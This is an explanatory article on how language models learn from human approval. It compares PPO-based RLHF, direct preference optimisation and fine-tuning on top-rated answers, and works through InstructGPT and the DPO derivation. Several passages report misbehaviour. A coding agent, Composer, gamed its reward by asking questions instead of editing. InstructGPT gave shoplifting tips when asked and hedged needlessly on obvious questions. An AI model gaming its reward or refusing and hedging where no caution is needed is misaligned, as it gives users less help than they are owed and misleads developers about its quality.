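# Direct preference optimisation and instruction-based training compared with PPO for learning from human approval

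## What human approval measures and how models learn from it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it because readers can often recognise a helpful or tactful answer even when nobody can write a rule for producing one. The best-known version fits a separate model to the judgements, then adjusts the language model to score well on it, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate model and trains the language model directly on the judgements. Other methods turn the feedback into instructions. Any comparison of these methods depends on what the judgements measure, because a model can improve on one measure of approval while getting worse on another.

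Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A prompt is the text that the model has to answer, which may be one question or a whole conversation. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers. It gives the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers then freeze a copy of this model as the reference policy, and later training should not move the policy too far from it. A reward is a number for how good an answer is. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, nobody observes this number, so developers have to infer it from what people say and do.

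### Comparisons, ratings and reactions

In a side-by-side comparison, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The two answers form a preference pair, one chosen and one rejected. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes comparisons as the usual training data and warns that the chosen answer need not be correct, since both answers may be wrong and the chosen one only less so.

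A graded rating places an answer on a scale, such as 1 to 7. Annotators can also grade a comparison, with labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models these labels as intervals on a continuous scale of reward difference, and the training procedure estimates the cut-off points from the data. Many pipelines discard the grades and record only which answer was preferred.

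Single reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a code suggestion accepted with a keystroke, come from ordinary users while they use a product. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe trying to learn from several, including "love" and thumbs-down reactions, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes.

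Ratings and comparisons can conflict even when people judge the same answers. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model of that year, then ranked each pair by its ratings, so that a 5 beat a 4. This ranking disagreed with the side-by-side choice in 58% of 500 human comparisons. That figure includes pairs that received equal ratings but a clear choice side by side, so outright reversals were less common. The disputed pairs were also closer in quality than the rest. The format still affected which system looked better. They trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, and used each to select the best of several sampled answers. When people judged side by side, the comparison-trained selector led the base model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people gave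 ratings, the leads were 4 and 5 points respectively.

### Approval rate and win rate

The approval rate is the share of a model's answers that receive a positive reaction. The win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which people prefer one model's answer to another's. Both are percentages of favourable judgements, but they measure different things, as a made-up test of models A and B on 100 prompts shows.

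| Prompts | Users approve of A | Users approve of B | Preferred side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Yes | Yes | B, narrowly |
| 10 | Yes | No | A |
| 10 | No | No | A on 5, B on 5 |
| **Total: 100** | **90** | **80** | **A on 15, B on 85** |

A has an approval rate of 90% against B's 80%, but it loses 85 of the 100 comparisons. The users' judgments are consistent. A comparison records which answer won but not whether either was good enough, so B's narrow wins count as much as A's wins on the ten prompts where users approved of A alone. B's small advantage on 80 prompts doesn't show up in the approval rates, because an approval records only whether an answer was good enough, not by how much.

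The approval rates hardly constrain the win rate. If we assume only that people always prefer an answer they approve of to one they do not, then with approval rates of 90% for A and 80% for B, A could win anywhere from 10 to all 100 of the comparisons, depending on how the approvals overlap and who wins the remaining pairs. The win rate does not determine the approval rates either, since B could keep its 85 wins even if stricter users rejected every answer from both models or more lenient users approved of every one. Which model is better depends on the use. A fails on fewer prompts, which matters where a bad answer does serious harm, while B gives the slightly better answer most of the time.

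*Preference learning made easy* (2025) presents a proof that win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone that respects both which answers people prefer and how often a model produces them. Accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs does not account for how often, because the model might almost never produce the answers in the set. The proof covers only evaluations built on comparisons. A thumbs-up carries information about an absolute standard, which comparisons leave out, so the proof is no reason to discard approval rates where a product collects them.

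### What moves an approval rate besides quality

Most users never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who do are unrepresentative. Suppose 80% of 10,000 answers satisfy their users, and 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users respond. The product collects 80 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 29%. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system with a raw rate of 34% and a corrected estimate of 83%, though the case comes from their own earlier filing. They also simulated selective feedback on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as a proxy for the truth. The raw average missed by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction came within 4 to 13 points, but only when they supplied outside knowledge about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Without it, their estimates missed by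 22 to 33 points, because the thumbs alone do not contain enough information to undo the bias.

Missing feedback is less of a problem for code suggestions, because a product can count an ignored suggestion as a rejection. The data then depend on how the product defines rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a set-up that records a rejection when the user makes other edits or does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user is still reading the suggestion.

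People also differ in how good an answer must be before they approve of it. *Measuring GitHub Copilot’s Impact on Productivity* matched survey responses from users of GitHub's coding assistant with their usage records from early 2022. Developers accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. Junior developers accepted more than senior ones, and the rate varied with the programming language and the time of day, although the model stayed the same. An influx of beginners could therefore raise the rate by itself. The study still found that acceptance rate was the best single usage measure of how productive developers felt, with a correlation of 0.24, or about 6% of the variation.

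Approval rates also depend on the mix of prompts, which some products control. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and may show nothing when the prediction is doubtful. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate their training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 25%. With a more elaborate reward of this kind, the new model had a 28% higher acceptance rate and made 21% fewer suggestions. If both figures are relative changes over the same volume of work, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Programmers got roughly the same help with fewer interruptions, which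 is a benefit, but a reader who saw only the 28% figure would probably assume they got more help.

Finally, people can base their approval only on what they can check at the time. A programmer may accept a code suggestion, then delete it an hour later after finding a bug. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company first optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the accepted characters that remain in the code.

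Win rates have the same weakness, including those from the language models that often stand in for human judges. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise flawed answers twice, once with a user's complaint in view and once without. They kept the cases where only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model which revision was better. On real conversations, this judge picked the fixed answer in 34% of cases when a large model had written the revisions and 54% when a small one had, with ties counted as misses. These two figures are shaky because another automated check decided what counted as fixed, and on real conversations it agreed with human annotators only slightly more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect). Agreement was strong, at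 0.81, for errors that the researchers had planted and a model had written complaints about. The corresponding figures for these errors were 55% and 81%, so the judge still often failed to prefer the fixed answer.

### From judgements to a training objective

To learn from comparisons, developers need a rule that connects choices to rewards. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

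The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The function $r(x,y)$ is the reward of an answer, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. A reward model is a language model with an extra output that produces $r(x,y)$. Developers train it to minimise the average of the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the preference pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.

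The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves each probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot show whether either answer would meet a user's threshold for approval, as in the 100-prompt example. For single reactions, Nie and colleagues therefore trained a yes-or-no classifier that estimates the probability of, say, a thumbs-up for one answer. They kept comparisons by trained annotators as their main reward because the reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering.

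The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that a single number captures an answer's worth, which implies that people who prefer answer A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Lambert notes that measured preferences can break this rule, and describes the model as a useful approximation.

Once there is a reward, the obvious next step is to make high-reward answers more likely. Pushed too far, this produces reward hacking: the policy finds answers that score well because of flaws in the reward, without the improvement that the reward was meant to track. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

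$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The first term inside the brackets is the average reward of answers that the policy $\pi$ produces. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's own answers. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference did adds $\beta \log 10$, about $2.3\beta$, to the penalty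 each time it appears. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, while a small one lets it change more in ways that raise the reward, even where the reward is mistaken.

### "Instruction-based RLHF" and three separate choices

From here on, "instruction-based training" means training that rewrites feedback as instructions, for example by relabelling a poor answer with an instruction that it does satisfy. This is an alternative to PPO. The term "instruction-based RLHF" is not standard, and it can also mean RLHF that teaches a model to follow instructions. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) did this using PPO, so in that sense there is no contrast between the two.

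The phrase "DPO against PPO" is imprecise because it covers three decisions: whether to train a reward model, which optimiser updates the policy, and whether training is offline or online. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, often from other models or earlier versions of the policy, while online training uses fresh answers from the current policy. Developers can combine these choices in many ways.

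| Method | Separate reward model | How the policy changes | Answers used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF pipeline | Yes | PPO | Online |
| Standard DPO | No | DPO loss on preference pairs | Offline |
| Online DPO | Optional | DPO loss on preference pairs | Online |
| Rejection sampling | Yes | Imitation of the highest-scoring answers | Sampled in batches from the starting model |
| Cursor Tab | No | Policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning | Online |

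If a PPO-trained model beats a DPO-trained one, the difference may come mostly from the fresh answers or the reward model rather than the optimiser.

In the standard pipeline, the policy writes new answers throughout training, but a reward model fitted to earlier human judgements scores them. Cursor collects new user reactions as well. Its Tab team needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and gather the reactions for the next update. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar loop for Composer, the company's coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. Collecting new reactions did not prevent reward hacking. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, with no penalty for code it didn't write. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell until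 the developers noticed and changed the reward.

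## InstructGPT and the reward-model pipeline with PPO

InstructGPT, the family of instruction-following models that OpenAI described in 2022, is the usual historical example of the standard RLHF pipeline. Lambert explains that RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

InstructGPT built on two earlier projects. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- or two-second clips from Atari games and robot simulations. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the choices and trained agents against it, using older algorithms because PPO appeared a month later. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts, this time with PPO. In 61%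 of comparisons, labellers preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the original posters. A model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries was preferred 43% of the time. For a larger version of the feedback-trained model, longer summaries explained about a third of its advantage over imitation alone.

### Demonstrations, rankings and the reward model

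*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict internet text. The largest version has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-3 often continued an instruction instead of following it. Given a French prompt for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote several more story prompts.

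In the first stage, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The data covered about 13,000 prompts, most of them also written by the contractors. After one pass through the data, the model started getting worse at predicting answers it had not seen. The developers still trained it for 16 passes because people's ratings of its answers kept rising.

The second stage used about 33,000 prompts, most of which customers had typed into OpenAI's website while trying an earlier version. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ preference pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The loss for one prompt is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over its pairs:

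$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_c,\, y_r)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen answer at 1.5 and the rejected one at 0.5, the pair contributes a loss of 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the labeller's order.

At first the developers shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. An answer from a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text eight times. They solved this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together, which also took less computation because the model processed each answer only once. Finally, they shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero, which leaves the loss unchanged.

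### PPO step by step

The third stage uses about 31,000 customer prompts and needs no new human labels, because the reward model replaces the labellers. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, where an agent takes one action after another. For a language model, each action is choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

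At the start of each cycle, the policy samples answers to 512 prompts, and the software records the probability the policy assigned to each sampled token. The policy changes during the cycle but these answers stay fixed, so the version that wrote them has its own symbol, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

Next comes scoring. The reward model reads each finished answer and gives it one score, $r(x,y)$, which counts as a reward for the last token. The KL penalty applies to every token. The reward for token $t$ is therefore

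$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. The token penalties add up to $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, whose average over the policy's answers is the KL penalty in the general RLHF objective. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the policy gives each a probability 10% higher than the reference policy did. The penalty is 100 × 0.02 × log 1.1, or about 0.19. In the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.19 means a 55% chance of winning a comparison, so even a small improvement in quality can pay for a fair amount of drift.

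According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason applies strongly to InstructGPT, because most of its human comparisons involved answers from models that had only imitated demonstrations. The reward model was trained on few answers from PPO-trained policies, so its scores became less reliable as the policy moved further from those imitation-trained models.

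A single score for a 100-token answer does not show which tokens helped. PPO therefore trains a value network, which predicts at each point in an answer how much reward is still to come. Let $V_t$ be its prediction just before token $t$, with a value of zero once the answer has ended. The change in prospects at token $t$ is $\delta_t$, and the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ combines it with the changes that follow:

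$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose a user asks when people first landed on the Moon. The policy has written "They landed in", and the value network predicts a reward of 1.0. The policy wrongly adds "1968", and the prediction falls to 0.2. It then adds a full stop, and the reward model scores the answer 0.1. If we ignore the KL penalty, $\delta$ is −0.8 for "1968" and −0.1 for the full stop. The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the advantage of "1968" is −0.8 and depends entirely on the value network's predictions. At 1, it is −0.9, the final score minus the prediction made before "1968". Setting $\lambda$ to 1 makes the advantage less sensitive to errors in the value network but noisier, because it also reflects everything the policy wrote afterwards. After each batch, training adjusts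 the value network to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed.

The last step changes the policy. Tokens with positive advantages should become more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, but a large change based on one batch can ruin the policy. PPO measures the change with the ratio $w_t$ of the token's new probability to its old one, and maximises

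$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(w_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit. InstructGPT used $\epsilon = 0.2$, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2. The table shows what happens to a token that began with a probability of 10%.

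| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect on the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 15% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the probability |
| −1 | 5% | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 15% | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the probability |

In the first and third rows, the policy has already moved more than 20% in the right direction, so moving further would not improve the objective. In the other two rows, it has moved the wrong way, and the objective still pushes it back. Clipping removes the incentive for a large change, but one can still happen because updates for other tokens alter the same parameters. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region (a limit on how far one update may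 move the policy) that takes little compute.

The original evidence for clipping came from seven robot simulations. Schulman and colleagues scaled the results so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best run scored 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while several versions with a KL penalty instead averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because the policy became much worse than random in one simulation. The networks were tiny, so clipping's advantage over the penalty may not carry over to language models.

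InstructGPT's developers split each batch of 512 answers into eight groups of 64, made one update for each group, then discarded the answers and sampled new ones. The full run used 256,000 answers, or 500 cycles and 4,000 updates. Clipping limits policy changes only within each cycle, so small changes could still add up over 500 cycles and take the policy far from its starting point. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this.

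### Memory and tuning

PPO needs four networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. For the largest InstructGPT, these had 175, 175, 6 and 6 billion parameters respectively, or 362 billion in total. At two bytes per parameter, they occupy about 724 gigabytes, before counting the extra data needed to train the policy and the value network. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model partly to save computation and partly because training was less stable with a larger one. The policy and the value network can share parameters to save memory, but Stiennon and colleagues found that updates to the value predictions could then damage the policy early in training. Some later algorithms, such as GRPO, don't use a value network.

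InstructGPT's final training run took much less computation than GPT-3's original training. It used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 and 4.9 for learning from demonstrations. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.

Tuning is hard because a fault in any network spoils the updates to the policy. An inaccurate value network credits the wrong tokens, and a flawed reward model scores bad answers too highly. Training is also sensitive to its settings. On the smaller models, without an addition to PPO described below, every run with a learning rate above about 0.000008 diverged. People gave poor ratings to policies trained with no KL penalty or with $\beta = 2$, and the best values of $\beta$ were around 0.01 to 0.02. At full size, the developers were able to try only two learning rates.

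### How OpenAI tested for improvement

The main measure was the win rate as judged by hired labellers. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training. OpenAI chose the labellers partly for how well they agreed with its researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers. The labellers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, so even a model that predicted one labeller perfectly would often be wrong about another.

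The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions being followed, so some of the original gap arose because GPT-3 produced the wrong kind of text without them. A more informative comparison is with the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations, which InstructGPT beat 73% of the time. This result shows that the rankings and the third stage added something beyond imitation, but it doesn't show that PPO was the best way to use the rankings, because the demonstration-only model was not trained on them. Ouyang and colleagues suggested trying simpler imitation methods on part of the comparison data.

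The best-known finding is that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. The chart behind this finding shows each model's win rate against the same opponent, the large model trained only on demonstrations. The small model followed instructions more reliably, but this does not mean it knew more or reasoned better. GPT-3 had not originally been trained to follow instructions.

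The researchers checked for the most obvious sources of bias in two ways. Customers had written the main test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got similar results. They also hired a second group of labellers, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers. In a related experiment, reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers inside it.

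InstructGPT was mostly more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common myths, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Labellers had preferred this same version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so their preference did not guarantee greater truthfulness.

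Whether InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for respectful language, an automatic scorer gave the large InstructGPT model a toxicity score of 0.196, compared with 0.233 for GPT-3 (lower is better). Without any such request, the scores were almost equal. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 0.285. InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones, and offered tips to a user who asked how to shoplift. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

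Training for approval also made the models worse at some standard tasks, a loss the researchers call an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they mixed PPO updates with ordinary training on GPT-3's original training text. The final InstructGPT models include this change. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | PPO | PPO with original text |
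|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

PPO accounts for most of the loss in translation performance, and mixing pretraining text into PPO training recovers much of it. On DROP, the demonstration-trained model already shows most of the loss, and adding pretraining text barely helps. The PPO runs started from a slightly different demonstration-trained model, so comparing the columns gives only a rough estimate of each stage's effect. Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not work on the smallest model, where even a hundredfold increase in $\beta$ did not restore the scores and greatly reduced the reward.

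### What the labellers could not settle

The second group of labellers agreed with the first, which showed that the models had not merely learned the first group's quirks. But both groups came from the same contracting companies, and neither had written the customers' prompts or would use the answers, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the customers would judge the same answers. Of the 19 labellers who answered a voluntary survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American. About 96% of the training data was in English. The developers had only one person's opinion on most comparisons in the training data.

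Labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, whereas in the final evaluation OpenAI told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in most cases. InstructGPT still won, so its advantage survived some change in the criteria. But the researchers wrote both sets of instructions and answered the labellers' questions, so anything they overlooked about what makes a good answer could affect both training and testing.

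InstructGPT's tendency to hedge shows how this can happen. When it was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that the result could not be predicted accurately, followed by a list of factors such as the size of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this tendency arose partly because they told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, so the labellers favoured cautious answers and the reward model learned to score them highly even where the answer was obvious. Judges with the same instructions would struggle to notice the problem, because they too might count the hedging as a virtue.

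### Fine-tuning on top-rated answers

The InstructGPT models that OpenAI's customers used for most of 2022 were trained with a simpler method than PPO. A footnote to OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), says that the deployed versions used the same human feedback but a "slightly different training method". OpenAI later named this method FeedME in an index of its models. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong forum discussion that draws on the index, text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate human demonstrations and model-generated answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used PPO. Scale AI, which supplied some of OpenAI's labellers, gives the same account in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* and also refers to the index.

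People give each sampled answer an absolute rating, like a thumbs-up. Developers keep only the answers with the top rating and train the model on them by minimising $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, the same loss used for demonstrations. This requires no reward model, value network or fresh sampling during training. However, it wastes much of the feedback, because developers discard an answer rated 6 along with one rated 1, and the model never trains on an example of what to avoid.

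The method can also pass on the habits of the models that wrote the answers. In the LessWrong discussion, Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT project, reportedly said that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models". The original poster had spent months attributing text-davinci-002's narrow, repetitive answers to RLHF before learning that the model had not used it. But text-davinci-002 could have copied the trait from the earlier models if some of them were trained with RLHF. Another participant pointed out that comparing it with text-davinci-003 would not settle the question, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what data each model was trained on.

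## Direct preference optimisation and its version for single ratings

Training only on top-rated answers, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002, gives a model no examples of what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from both answers in a preference pair and aims to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It needs neither a reward model nor PPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the same KL-penalised objective that the standard RLHF pipeline uses. It shows that the best policy for a given reward encodes that reward in its probabilities, so developers can fit the policy directly to people's choices.

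### From the objective to a loss on pairs

Start with one prompt $x$ and suppose that we know the reward $r(x,y)$ of every answer. The best policy maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Dividing that quantity by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

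The two sides are equal because $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$. The denominator on the right gives each answer a weight, but the weights do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z(x)$, makes them a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

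The quantity to minimise can be rewritten as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives A 20% of the time and B 80%, A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The weights are $0.2 \times e^2 = 1.48$ for A and 0.8 for B, so $Z$ is 2.28. The optimal policy gives A 65% of the time and B 35%.

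A real prompt has far too many answers for this calculation. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over answers of every length. PPO avoids the sum by improving the policy through trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues instead took the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

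In the two-answer example, the first term is 0.59 for A and −0.41 for B, and $\beta \log Z$ is 0.41. Adding $\beta \log Z$ to each first term gives back the rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B.

The formula still contains $Z(x)$, but that term is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels when we compare a chosen answer $y_c$ with a rejected answer $y_r$:

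$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell^*(y_c) - \ell^*(y_r)]\big), \qquad \ell^*(y) = \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This expresses people's choices through the optimal policy alone. Nobody has the optimal policy, so DPO puts the policy under training in its place and adjusts it to fit the recorded choices. The loss is the average, over the preference pairs, of

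$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_c) - \ell(y_r)]\big), \qquad \ell(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the same loss that developers use to train a reward model, except that $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ replaces the reward model's score. In principle, one can turn any reward function into this form by adding a number that depends only on the prompt, as long as the reference policy gives every answer a nonzero probability. Adding this number changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy, so the replacement loses no generality.

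DPO and the reward-model pipeline therefore have the same optimum, but only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the pairs cover the answers that matter. The language model must also be flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$, as Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*. When these conditions fail, DPO can even lower the average reward, as a three-answer example in the next section shows.

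The two methods also control drift differently. PPO applies the KL penalty to answers that the policy has just written, whereas DPO computes its loss only on answers in the dataset. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, so nothing directly limits the policy's drift before training reaches that solution.

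### One pair, step by step

The log-ratio of an answer is $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is 7.4 times as likely as the reference policy to give the chosen answer, and 0.37 times as likely to give the rejected one. The margin, which is the quantity inside $\sigma$, is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The modelled probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference policy are identical, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

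The gradient of the loss determines how each pair changes the policy. With $m$ for the margin, it is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

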